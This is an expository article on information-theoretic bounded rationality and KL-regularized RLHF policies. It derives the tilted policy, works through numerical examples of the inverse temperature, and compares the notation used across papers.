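# Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality and the Inverse Temperature of KL-Regularized Policies

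## Background: policies, rewards, and the price of departing from a starting policy

Information-theoretic bounded rationality is a theory of choice for agents with limited resources. An agent starts with a default way of acting and can change it to gain utility, but it incurs a penalty that depends on how far the new behavior is from the default. The inverse temperature, written $\alpha$, determines how much utility a given departure must add to be worthwhile. At $\alpha = 0$ the agent keeps its default, and as $\alpha$ grows without limit it becomes a maximizer, which always takes the best option available. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) drew the theory together in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* from roughly a decade of work in machine learning and control, with older precursors in economics.

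The same trade-off appears in language model training. Developers commonly tune a model to give answers that people prefer, while penalizing it for drifting from the original model. This penalty has the same mathematical form as the theory's penalty for changing behavior.

### Policies and expected utility

A policy maps each situation to a probability distribution over actions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses this definition, and its first example is a thermostat, where the situation is the room temperature and the actions are turning the heater on or off. A language model is also a policy. The situation is the prompt, the action is a complete answer, and the model assigns a probability to every answer it could give.

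A utility function $U$ assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. In reinforcement learning, where a system improves by trial and error, the reward plays this role. When outcomes are uncertain, the standard theory uses expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bounded Rationality* gives the example of a gamble that loses €10 or wins €20 with equal probability. If utility is just money, the expected utility is €5, and it falls to zero if the probability of losing rises to two thirds.

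John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function. That function has no natural unit. Adding a constant to it or multiplying it by a positive number leaves the preferences it represents unchanged, as Braun and Ortega (2014) note in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality and ε-Optimality*. The choice of unit has no effect when the agent only compares utilities with one another, but it matters a good deal when the agent weighs utility against something else, such as distance from a default.

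An agent that maximizes expected utility never needs to randomize, at least when it faces no opponent. Expected utility is linear in the policy's probabilities, so shifting probability from a worse action to a better one always increases it, and at least one of the best policies puts all its probability on a single action. The agent's earlier behavior doesn't affect which policies are best.

### Bounded rationality

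That action can be hard to find. Ortega and colleagues use the example of looking for the longest straw. Anyone can measure a few straws, but with a huge, unsorted heap there is no obvious improvement on picking straws at random until one is long enough. Herbert Simon, the economist and political scientist who introduced the term "bounded rationality" in the 1950s, pointed out that solving chess exactly would mean evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe.

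Simon proposed satisficing as an alternative to maximizing. A satisficer looks through the options until one reaches a preset aspiration level, and takes it. Someone who rents the first two-bedroom flat below a certain price is satisficing, and has no preference among the flats that pass. (Ortega and colleagues also describe their own agent as satisficing, but its acceptance test is random and passes better options more often. Here the word keeps Simon's meaning.)

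Later researchers took Simon's idea in conflicting directions. Some subtract the cost of deliberation from the utility, so that the agent looks for the policy with the highest $U(\pi) - C(\pi)$, where $C$ might count computing time. The statistician I. J. Good called a version of this "type II" rationality, and it remains common in economics. Ortega and colleagues object that it leads to a regress. If we rename $U - C$ as $U'$, the agent faces another ordinary maximization problem, and solving that problem has its own cost, which calls for a further correction. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, object on more practical grounds that deciding how to deliberate is often harder than the original decision.

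Russell and Subramanian move the optimization from the agent to its designer. Roughly, an agent is bounded-optimal if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better in the same environment. The program may be crude, and it need not reason about its own reasoning. Researchers in the heuristics tradition, among them Gerd Gigerenzer and Reinhard Selten, give up on general principles of optimality and study simple rules that work in particular environments. One such rule gives every relevant factor the same weight and counts them up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it has predicted new cases better than linear regression when the sample was small.

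The information-theoretic family measures an agent's effort by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of its final policy from its starting one, rather than by time or memory. The agent's objective, called free energy, is expected utility minus $1/\alpha$ times this divergence. Ortega and colleagues present the approach as a middle ground between optimizing and rejecting optimization. The agent samples options at random until its resources run out, and it appears to have made the best trade-off between utility and effort only to an outside observer. In *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega and Lee (2014) add that the agent cannot reason about its own use of resources, which they regard as a fundamental difference from the meta-reasoning approach. Ortega and colleagues say that the exact relationship between the divergence term and the usual computer-science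 measures of time and memory is unknown.

### KL divergence

Let $\pi_0$ be the base policy, meaning the probabilities before any optimization, and $\pi$ the new policy. The KL divergence is the average, under the new policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

KL divergence is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If an agent chooses between options A and B with equal probability and then shifts to choosing A 90% of the time, the divergence is $0.9 \ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 \ln(0.1/0.5)$, or about 0.37 nats. If the agent instead starts at 90/10 and ends at 50/50, the divergence is about 0.51 nats. Lambert therefore warns that "KL distance", a common term in conversation, is loose because the quantity does not meet the formal requirements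 for a distance.

Because the asymmetric KL divergence averages over the new policy, it heavily penalizes taking up options that the base policy rarely chose, and only mildly penalizes dropping options that it chose often. Giving up B entirely, from a base of 50/50, produces a divergence of $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats. Always choosing an option to which the base policy gave a 1% chance produces a divergence of $\ln 100$, about 4.6 nats. If the base policy gave the option no chance at all, the divergence is infinite, and no finite gain in utility can offset the penalty.

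Developers can't compute the KL divergence between the new and base policies exactly, because that would require summing over every possible answer to a prompt. As Lambert explains, they instead estimate it by sampling answers from the new policy and averaging the difference between the two policies' log probabilities.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model when people can recognize good behavior but cannot write down a formula for it. It usually has three steps. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, is an early and well-documented example.

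1. Developers start from a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text, and teach it to follow instructions by having it imitate examples. OpenAI started from GPT-3 and used about 13,000 prompts, with demonstrations from hired labelers. The resulting model serves as the base policy $\pi_0$.
2. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. OpenAI's labelers ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, over some 33,000 prompts. The difference between two answers' rewards represents the log odds that a person prefers one to the other, so a difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance.
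3. They let the language model answer prompts, score the answers with the reward model, and use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a KL penalty for moving away from $\pi_0$.

With $x$ for a prompt and $y$ for an answer, the objective in the last step is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[U(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

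The KL coefficient $\beta$ is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of KL divergence from the starting policy. The reward $U$ is the reward model's score. This score is a proxy reward estimated from a limited number of human judgments, and it can differ from the true utility $V$ that the designers care about.

The two-option example shows the price at work. Say answer A earns a reward of 1 and answer B earns 0. Moving from 50/50 to 90/10 raises the expected reward by 0.4 and uses up 0.37 nats. At $\beta = 0.1$ the move costs 0.037 and is a bargain. At $\beta = 2$ it costs 0.74, and the model would do better to stay where it was. (The best policy for any given $\beta$ has a closed form: the base probabilities multiplied by $\exp(U/\beta)$ and rescaled to sum to one.)

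*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) gives several reasons for penalizing departure from the starting policy, none of which concerns the effort of computing an answer. The penalty preserves some variety in the answers and keeps them within the range of text where the reward model's scores are valid. In the story-continuation tasks, labelers judged only style, so the researchers also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

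Ziegler and colleagues followed Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) in penalizing departures from a starting policy. *Sequence Tutor*, the 2016 paper, tuned a melody-writing network to obey rules of music theory without losing what it had learned from existing melodies. It drew on KL control, a branch of control theory in which a controller is penalized for deviating from a prior policy. Ortega and colleagues consider KL control closely related to their theory but interpret the randomness differently. In their theory it comes from the agent's limited capacity to process information, whereas in KL control it comes from the environment. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still use a KL penalty as of 2026.

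### Notation

Papers on RLHF and on bounded rationality both use the letter $\beta$, often with opposite meanings. In RLHF papers, a large $\beta$ usually keeps the model close to its starting policy. In *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities* (2013) and *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018), $\beta$ is the inverse temperature, so a large $\beta$ means near-perfect rationality.

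Readers can't always infer the meaning of $\beta$ from a paper's field. *Bounded Rational Decision-Making in Feedforward Neural Networks* (2016) belongs to the bounded-rationality literature, but its objective weights utility by $1-\beta$ and divergence by $\beta$, so $\beta$ close to 1 describes an agent with no resources and $\beta$ close to 0 describes a fully rational one. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), a paper on training with feedback from AI systems, uses the same weighting.

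| Work | Quantity to maximize | Inverse temperature $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ortega and colleagues; Braun and Ortega | $U - \mathrm{KL}/\alpha$ | $\alpha$ |
| *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities*; *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* | $U - \mathrm{KL}/\beta$ | $\beta$ |
| Ziegler and colleagues; Lambert | $U - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ | $1/\beta$ |
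| Jaques and colleagues | $U/c - \mathrm{KL}$ | $1/c$ |
| *Bounded Rational Decision-Making in Feedforward Neural Networks*; *RLAIF vs. RLHF* | $(1-\beta)\,U - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ | $(1-\beta)/\beta$ |

From here on, $\alpha$ is the inverse temperature and $\beta$ is the KL coefficient, with $\alpha = 1/\beta$, even when a source uses different letters. Decision theorists call the base policy the prior, and people who train language models call it the reference model.

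### Two questions

With the symbols aligned, the RLHF objective for a single prompt and the theory's free energy are the same expression. This match does not establish that a language model trained with RLHF is bounded-rational in the theory's sense, since, as Ortega and colleagues point out, for any policy one can construct an objective that it optimizes. Whether the model is bounded-rational depends largely on whether the divergence measures a limit on the model's own processing or only a restraint that developers impose during training, and on how close training comes to the optimum.

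The other question is whether raising $\alpha$ simply means more maximization. In the limit, the model does maximize $U$. At the finite values that developers use, it stops short of maximizing. So do a satisficer and a quantilizer, which samples from the top fraction of the base policy, but it is not obvious that a model with finite $\alpha$ resembles either. It is also unclear how much safety the penalty adds when $U$ and $V$ differ. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that a KL penalty does not mitigate errors in the reward when those errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme overestimates are much more common than under a bell curve.

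## The free-energy objective and what the inverse temperature does

Written out in full, the free energy of a policy $\pi$ is

$$F_\alpha[\pi] \;=\; \sum_a \pi(a)\,U(a)\;-\;\frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_a \pi(a)\,\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

The first term is expected utility, and the second is a penalty of $1/\alpha$ units of utility per nat of KL divergence from $\pi_0$. For a language model, the sums run over all possible answers to one prompt.

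### Deriving the tilted policy

The policy that maximizes free energy has a simple formula. In *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, Dymetman (2026) derives it without calculus, using only rearrangement and the fact that the KL divergence between two distributions is never negative and is zero only when they are identical.

First write each utility as a logarithm, $U(a) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log e^{\alpha U(a)}$. Both terms of the free energy are now averages of logarithms under $\pi$, so they combine:

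$$F_\alpha[\pi] \;=\; -\frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_a \pi(a)\,\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)\,e^{\alpha U(a)}}$$

This is almost a KL divergence, except that the numbers $\pi_0(a)\,e^{\alpha U(a)}$ do not sum to one. Dividing them by their total, $Z_\alpha$, gives a proper distribution, the tilted policy:

$$\pi_\alpha(a) \;=\; \frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{\alpha U(a)}}{Z_\alpha}, \qquad Z_\alpha \;=\; \sum_a \pi_0(a)\,e^{\alpha U(a)}$$

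Substituting $Z_\alpha\,\pi_\alpha(a)$ for the denominator leaves

$$F_\alpha[\pi] \;=\; \frac{1}{\alpha}\log Z_\alpha \;-\; \frac{1}{\alpha}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\alpha)$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$. It is zero when $\pi = \pi_\alpha$ and lowers the free energy otherwise, so the tilted policy is the unique maximizer. This requires $Z_\alpha$ to be finite, which holds whenever there are finitely many actions or utility has an upper bound. Using any other policy lowers the free energy by that policy's KL divergence from the tilted policy, divided by $\alpha$.

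The formula is easiest to read through odds. For any two actions $a$ and $b$,

$$\frac{\pi_\alpha(a)}{\pi_\alpha(b)} \;=\; \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\; e^{\alpha\,(U(a)-U(b))}$$

An advantage of one unit of utility multiplies the base odds by $e^\alpha$, whatever other actions are available.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, note that the tilted policy is the ideal solution of both RLHF and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO relies on solving the tilted-policy formula for utility, which gives $U(a) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\frac{\pi_\alpha(a)}{\pi_0(a)} + \frac{1}{\alpha}\log Z_\alpha$, so the ratio of the two policies can be used in place of the reward. Dandapanthula and colleagues call it a simplifying assumption that real training reaches the tilted policy.

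### A four-action example

Suppose an agent can take actions A, B, C and D, with utilities 0, 1, 2 and 3. Its base policy assigns them probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, so better actions are less likely.

At $\alpha = 1$ the factors $e^{\alpha U}$ are 1, 2.72, 7.39 and 20.1. Multiplying them by the base probabilities gives 0.70, 0.54, 0.67 and 0.20, which add up to $Z_1 = 2.11$. Dividing each product by $Z_1$ gives the second row below.

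| $\alpha$ | Probabilities of A, B, C, D | Expected utility | KL divergence (nats) | Variance of utility | $\frac{1}{\alpha}\log Z_\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700, 0.200, 0.090, 0.010 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.332, 0.258, 0.315, 0.095 | 1.17 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.063, 0.133, 0.442, 0.363 | 2.10 | 1.80 | 0.74 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 0.006, 0.033, 0.297, 0.664 | 2.62 | 3.05 | 0.34 | 1.60 |
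| 5 | 0.000, 0.001, 0.057, 0.942 | 2.94 | 4.25 | 0.06 | 2.09 |
| $\infty$ | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 4.61 | 0 | 3 |

At $\alpha = 1$, an agent that always took D would have a free energy of $3 - 4.61 = -1.61$, far below the 0.41 it would get by keeping the base policy. At $\alpha = 3$, the penalty for always taking D falls to 1.54, and the resulting free energy of 1.46 is not far below the optimum of 1.60. D becomes the most likely action only once $\alpha$ exceeds $\ln 9$, about 2.2, because C is nine times as likely as D under the base policy and D's extra unit of utility doesn't make up for that at lower $\alpha$.

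### The two ends of the scale

At $\alpha = 0$, every factor $e^{\alpha U}$ equals 1 and the tilted policy is the base policy. As $\alpha$ grows, the factor for the best action outgrows all the others, and the probability of every inferior action goes to zero. An action that the base policy never takes has probability zero at every $\alpha$, however high its utility. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes the limit for language models as concentration on the highest-reward responses that the reference policy supports. Probabilities of exactly zero are unusual in language models, but the probability of a whole answer can be extremely small.

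When several actions tie for best, the odds between them stay as the base policy set them, because actions with equal utility get the same factor at every $\alpha$. Ortega and colleagues say that the policy becomes uniform over the tied actions, which is true only if the base policy made them equally likely. If C also had a utility of 3, the limit would be 0.9 for C and 0.1 for D. The divergence would stop at $\ln 10$, about 2.30 nats, since the base policy already picked one of the two best actions a tenth of the time. The uniform rule is correct in the earlier *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Braun, 2011), because the formula it applies to there has no base policy. An ordinary maximizer of expected utility is indifferent to how it splits probability among tied actions, but the tilted policy approaches the split closest to the base policy.

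A negative $\alpha$ gives a policy that favors bad outcomes and minimizes the free energy instead of maximizing it. In the example, the agent always takes A in the limit $\alpha \to -\infty$, with a divergence of 0.36 nats. In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, Ortega and Braun (2012) call this limit perfectly "anti-rational" and use negative values mainly to model an agent's pessimism about its environment.

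The quantity $\frac{1}{\alpha}\log Z_\alpha$ in the last column of the table is the highest free energy the agent can reach. Ortega and colleagues call it the certainty-equivalent, because a guaranteed utility of that size would be worth as much to the agent as the decision itself. At $\alpha = 1$ it is 0.75, which is the expected utility of 1.17 minus a KL penalty of 0.43 (the figures are rounded). As $\alpha$ increases from $-\infty$ to $+\infty$, the certainty-equivalent rises from the worst utility to the best, and at $\alpha = 0$ it equals the base policy's average. The same expression therefore covers the three ways a game-playing program values a position. In Ortega and colleagues' example of backgammon, $\alpha$ is positive for the player's own moves, zero for the dice and negative for the opponent's replies.

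### A price on divergence or a cap on it

A limit on processing seems closer to a fixed constraint than to a penalty. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* uses such a constraint, defining an agent as bounded-rational if it maximizes expected utility while keeping its average divergence below a set number of nats. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) define language model alignment the same way in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, and prove that the only solution is a tilted policy whose $\alpha$ depends on the cap.

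The identity for free energy gives a short proof. Suppose the tilted policy for some positive $\alpha$ uses exactly $D$ nats, and let $\pi$ be any other policy that uses at most $D$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;=\; F_\alpha[\pi] + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\;\le\; F_\alpha[\pi_\alpha] + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}D \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\alpha}[U]$$

In the four-action example, a cap of 1 nat selects the policy with $\alpha \approx 1.46$ and an expected utility of about 1.64. Raising the cap raises $\alpha$ until the cap reaches 4.61 nats. At that point the agent can take D every time, so a larger cap makes no difference.

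*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves for RLHF that every solution to the problem with a divergence penalty also solves some problem with a divergence cap, and vice versa. Dymetman instead minimizes the divergence needed to reach a given expected utility, and the solution is again a tilted policy. Increasing $\alpha$ from zero therefore traces the best possible trade-off between reward and divergence, which *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes as the target of many reinforcement learning methods.

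With more than one prompt, a fixed penalty per nat or a cap on the average divergence gives every prompt the same $\alpha$, and the policy diverges more from the reference on prompts where the rewards differ widely. Yang and colleagues instead cap the divergence for each prompt separately, so $\alpha$ varies from prompt to prompt. Where the available answers earn nearly equal rewards, $\alpha$ must be very high for the policy to reach the cap, which magnifies small differences in reward that would have little effect under a fixed penalty.

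Yang and colleagues also show that if a policy stays within the cap and its expected reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable, its divergence from the tilted policy is at most $\alpha\varepsilon$. This bound loosens as $\alpha$ grows. In the example at $\alpha = 3$, a policy within 0.01 of the best expected utility is within 0.03 nats of $\pi_\alpha$.

### How fast expected utility rises

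Differentiating $\log Z_\alpha$ with respect to $\alpha$ gives the expected utility of the tilted policy:

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\log Z_\alpha \;=\; \frac{\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,U(a)\,e^{\alpha U(a)}}{Z_\alpha} \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\alpha}[U]$$

Differentiating again, with the quotient rule, gives the rate at which expected utility changes:

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\alpha}[U] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\alpha}[U^2]-\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\alpha}[U]\big)^2 \;=\; \mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\alpha}(U)$$

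A variance is never negative, so raising $\alpha$ never lowers expected utility, and it raises it strictly as long as the policy still mixes actions of different utility. (This concerns the $U$ in the formula. If $U$ is only a proxy, true utility may fall.)

As $\alpha$ increases, each action's probability changes at the rate $\pi_\alpha(a)\,\big(U(a) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\alpha}[U]\big)$, so an action gains probability exactly while its utility is above the current average. B becomes more likely until the average reaches 1, at $\alpha \approx 0.8$, and C until it reaches 2, at $\alpha \approx 1.9$. Each then becomes less likely, and only D gains probability at every step.

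The gain in expected utility from raising $\alpha$ must eventually shrink, because the variance of utility goes to zero as the policy concentrates on the best action, though it can grow at first. In the example, the variance rises from 0.48 to about 1.0 before it falls, and expected utility rises by 0.76 between $\alpha = 0$ and 1, by 0.93 between 1 and 2, and by 0.52 between 2 and 3. The base policy takes A most of the time, so a small increase in $\alpha$ spreads out its choices before a larger one narrows them again.

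Measured against divergence, the returns diminish all the way. The identity gives $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\alpha\,\|\,\pi_0) = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\alpha}[U] - \log Z_\alpha$, and *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, differentiates this to show that divergence grows at the rate $\alpha\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\alpha}(U)$. Dividing one rate by the other, the variance cancels:

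$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\alpha}[U]}{d\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\alpha\,\|\,\pi_0)} \;=\; \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

At its optimum, an agent gains $1/\alpha$ units of utility from the last nat it uses, which equals the objective's penalty per nat. In the example, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 yields an average of 1.8 units per additional nat, raising it from 1 to 2 yields 0.7, and raising it from 3 without limit yields 0.25.

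The first small departures from the base policy can raise expected utility the most per nat of divergence. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) show in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* that near the base policy, gains grow with the square root of the divergence. In the example, about a hundredth of a nat is enough to raise expected utility from 0.41 to 0.51.

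At large $\alpha$, how quickly the shortfall from the maximum shrinks depends on whether the options are discrete or continuous. With a few distinct actions, it shrinks exponentially, from 0.06 at $\alpha = 5$ to 0.0004 at $\alpha = 10$. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) analyzes a case where the reward varies smoothly with a single continuous quantity, and finds that the variance shrinks only as $1/\alpha^2$. The shortfall then shrinks as $1/\alpha$, so doubling $\alpha$ halves it. The divergence also grows without limit, in proportion to $\log\alpha$, because no single point has positive base probability.

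### The units of utility

Utility and inverse temperature enter the tilted policy only through their product, $\alpha U$. If the utilities in the example were 0, 3, 6 and 9, the policy at $\alpha = 1$ would be the one in the $\alpha = 3$ row. Doubling every utility has the same effect on the policy as doubling $\alpha$ or halving the KL coefficient $\beta$. Adding a constant to every utility doesn't change the policy, because the resulting factor cancels between the numerator and $Z_\alpha$.

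A value of $\alpha$ can therefore be interpreted only once the unit of utility is fixed. RLHF has a natural unit, at least before developers rescale the rewards, because the reward model scores answers on a log-odds scale. If two answers' rewards differ by 1, people prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. When the base model produces both answers equally often, the tilted policy at $\alpha = 1$ gives the higher-scoring answer 73% of their combined probability, which matches the human preference rate. At $\beta = 0.1$, or $\alpha = 10$, it favors that answer by about 22,000 to 1. Halving all the rewards without changing $\beta$ would reduce those odds to about 150 to 1.

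Ortega and colleagues treat decision problems as equivalent when they have the same choice probabilities and the same certainty-equivalent. Together, these conditions determine how the utilities must be scaled and shifted when $\alpha$ changes. If $\alpha$ is halved, each utility's distance from the certainty-equivalent must double. In the example, the certainty-equivalent at $\alpha = 3$ is 1.60, so utilities of −1.60, 0.40, 2.40 and 4.40 give an equivalent problem at $\alpha = 1.5$. Someone who observes only the base policy and the final policy can recover $\alpha U$ up to a constant, but cannot distinguish strong preferences from a high inverse temperature.

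The divergence of the final policy doesn't have this ambiguity, since it depends only on the two policies. Choi and colleagues use it to measure the strength of optimization because their proxy scores and human ratings need not share a scale.

Repeated training can raise $\alpha$ without any change to the stated coefficient. Some developers periodically replace the reference model with the latest trained model and continue training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that each round multiplies the previous policy by $e^{\alpha U}$, so $k$ ideal rounds equal a single round at $k\alpha$. In the four-action example, three rounds at $\alpha = 1$ move the policy 0.43, 0.44 and 0.22 nats, each measured from the round before. Together they produce the policy for $\alpha = 3$, which is 3.05 nats from the original. In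 the paper's experiments, the equivalence held for the reward model's score, but resetting the reference produced a significantly higher true reward than lowering $\beta$ did. The algebra doesn't explain this difference, and the paper looks for an explanation in the path that training takes.

### Ortega and Braun's formulation

Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun reached this objective by asking how utilities relate to probabilities. Their *A conversion between utility and information* (2009) treats rewards as logarithms of probabilities. *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence* (2010) derives this relation from three conditions. Utility must depend on probability alone, more probable events must have higher utility, and gains must add, so the gain from coffee and a croissant equals the gain from the coffee plus the gain from the croissant once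 one has the coffee. Only a logarithm meets all three conditions, and they do not fix its scale, which is $1/\alpha$.

This use of "utility" is unusual because it infers an agent's preferences from what the agent tends to do. The 2011 paper made the idea more useful for decision theory by adding an initial policy. Utility now describes what pushes the agent away from its starting behavior, and the KL term penalizes the change. Ortega and Braun called the combined quantity "free utility". They also used $\alpha$ for the temperature, whereas here it denotes the inverse temperature. They presented the theory in thermodynamic terms in the 2012 preprint, and the journal version appeared in *Proceedings of the Royal Society A* (Ortega and Braun, 2013).

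The vocabulary comes from a physical analogy. Compressing a single-molecule gas to a fraction $p$ of its volume at constant temperature $T$ takes work $-kT\ln p$, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. Each nat of confinement takes $kT$ of work, just as each nat of divergence carries a penalty of $1/\alpha$. Moving a system away from its starting state therefore takes more work at a higher temperature.

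| Statistical physics | Decision theory |
|---|---|
| Negative energy | Utility, $U$ |
| Temperature | Price of a nat, $1/\alpha$ |
| Gibbs or Boltzmann distribution | Tilted policy, $\pi_\alpha$ |
| Partition function | Normalizing total, $Z_\alpha$ |
| Heat, the energy that cannot do work | Divergence charge, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}/\alpha$ |
| Work | Certainty-equivalent, $\frac{1}{\alpha}\log Z_\alpha$ |

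The agent here maximizes free energy, whereas physicists minimize it. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that their quantity is strictly the negative of a difference between two free energies, but they call it "free energy" for convenience.

Ortega and Braun say that most of their mathematics comes from statistical physics and that their main contribution is to derive and interpret it as a theory of bounded rationality. In psychology, R. Duncan Luce had already studied a family of random choice rules that includes theirs, and in economics, Daniel McFadden had shown that the rule arises when an agent maximizes utilities with a certain kind of random noise added. In game theory, quantal response equilibrium assumes that players choose this way from a uniform starting point. Ortega and Braun's version is distinctive for its base policy, which need not be uniform.

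Critics of the older rules object that under these rules the odds between two options never depend on what else is available, whereas people's choices often do. The tilted policy has the same property as long as the base policy and $\alpha$ stay fixed. Ortega and Braun reply that a new option may change both. That makes the theory more flexible but harder to test, unless something other than the choices determines the base policy and $\alpha$.

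Control theorists arrived at the same exponential form separately in the 2000s, and Dymetman writes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it on their own. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026), which studies how quickly a learner can find good actions by trial and error, still uses the physics term "inverse temperature" for the parameter.

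## Why departure from the base policy is counted as a processing cost

The algebra of free energy holds whatever the KL term stands for. Ortega and colleagues interpret this term as the effort of deliberating and support that interpretation with a model in which an agent deliberates by searching at random.

### The regress in meta-reasoning

They first reject meta-reasoning, in which the agent weighs the cost of deliberation against its benefits. This leads to a regress, because every attempt to count that cost adds another level of reasoning with its own costs. They add that the higher-level problem is typically harder than the original. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* makes a similar practical point. In one of its cases, an agent must divide its thinking time among several problems, each with an algorithm whose answer improves the longer it runs. The approach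 is impractical if working out the best division is itself too complex.

However, *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991) shows that the regress does not make models of limited rationality inconsistent. Lipman extends the hierarchy past every finite level and obtains a model of how the agent perceives its options, including every way of refining those perceptions. In that model the agent must choose the option it perceives as best. This result supports economists who describe limited agents as optimizers, but it doesn't give the agent a way to decide with less computation. The philosophy paper *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* reviews two other responses: weakening the norms of rationality, or judging behavior by the deliberation that produced it.

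In Ortega and colleagues' own account, the agent runs out of resources unexpectedly, and only an outside observer sees a trade-off. Formally, nature secretly picks a penalty function to subtract from utility. The agent computes solutions for one possible penalty after another and stops when it reaches the one nature picked. Many different penalties would fit this account, so singling out KL divergence takes a further argument.

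### The cost of a random search

Suppose the agent draws points at random from a reference set until one lands in a target subset. If the subset makes up a fraction $p$ of the reference set, the agent needs $1/p$ draws on average.

Ortega and colleagues impose three requirements on the cost of such a search. It must depend only on $p$, and continuously. Less probable targets must cost more. And costs must add up over stages, so that narrowing the search to a fraction $p$, and then to a fraction $q$ of what is left, costs the same as narrowing it to $pq$ in one step:

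$$f(pq) = f(p) + f(q)$$

Only a logarithm satisfies all three, which gives

$$f(p) = -\frac{1}{\alpha}\log p$$

for some positive $\alpha$. The argument has the same form as Ortega and Braun's earlier derivation of utility from the coffee and the croissant, with search cost in place of gains.

The average number of draws is $1/p$, so this cost is $1/\alpha$ times the logarithm of that number. A target that takes up a hundredth of the reference set costs only twice as much as one that takes up a tenth, although it takes ten times as many draws. This follows from the additivity requirement, which gives a single search with a one-in-a-hundred chance of success the same cost as two successive searches with a one-in-ten chance each, even though the single search takes 100 draws on average and the two together take 20. An agent that used a fixed amount of time or energy per draw would violate this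 requirement, which Ortega and colleagues assume rather than argue for.

### From search cost to free energy

To apply this to a policy, picture the base policy as a region divided into parts, one for each action, with areas equal to the base probabilities. Deliberation keeps a fraction $k(a)$ of each part and discards the rest. The total area kept is $p = \sum_a \pi_0(a)\,k(a)$, and the new policy is what remains after rescaling, $\pi(a) = \pi_0(a)\,k(a)/p$. Taking logarithms, averaging over the new policy and multiplying by $-1/\alpha$ gives

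$$-\frac{1}{\alpha}\log p \;=\; \sum_a \pi(a)\left[-\frac{1}{\alpha}\log k(a)\right] \;+\; \frac{1}{\alpha}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The left side is the cost of the whole search. The first term on the right is the average cost the agent would face if it knew in advance which action it would end up with, and the KL term is the extra cost of not knowing this in advance.

Ortega and colleagues define an action's utility as a constant $U^*$ minus the action's own search cost, so that $U(a) = U^* + \frac{1}{\alpha}\log k(a)$. The cost of the whole search then equals $U^* - F_\alpha[\pi]$, so minimizing it means maximizing the free energy $F_\alpha[\pi]$.

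The search cost in this derivation therefore has two parts, the KL term and the average shortfall of utility below $U^*$. The derivation also treats utility as a by-product of search, whereas in an ordinary decision the agent starts with utilities and has to find a good action.

### Rejection sampling

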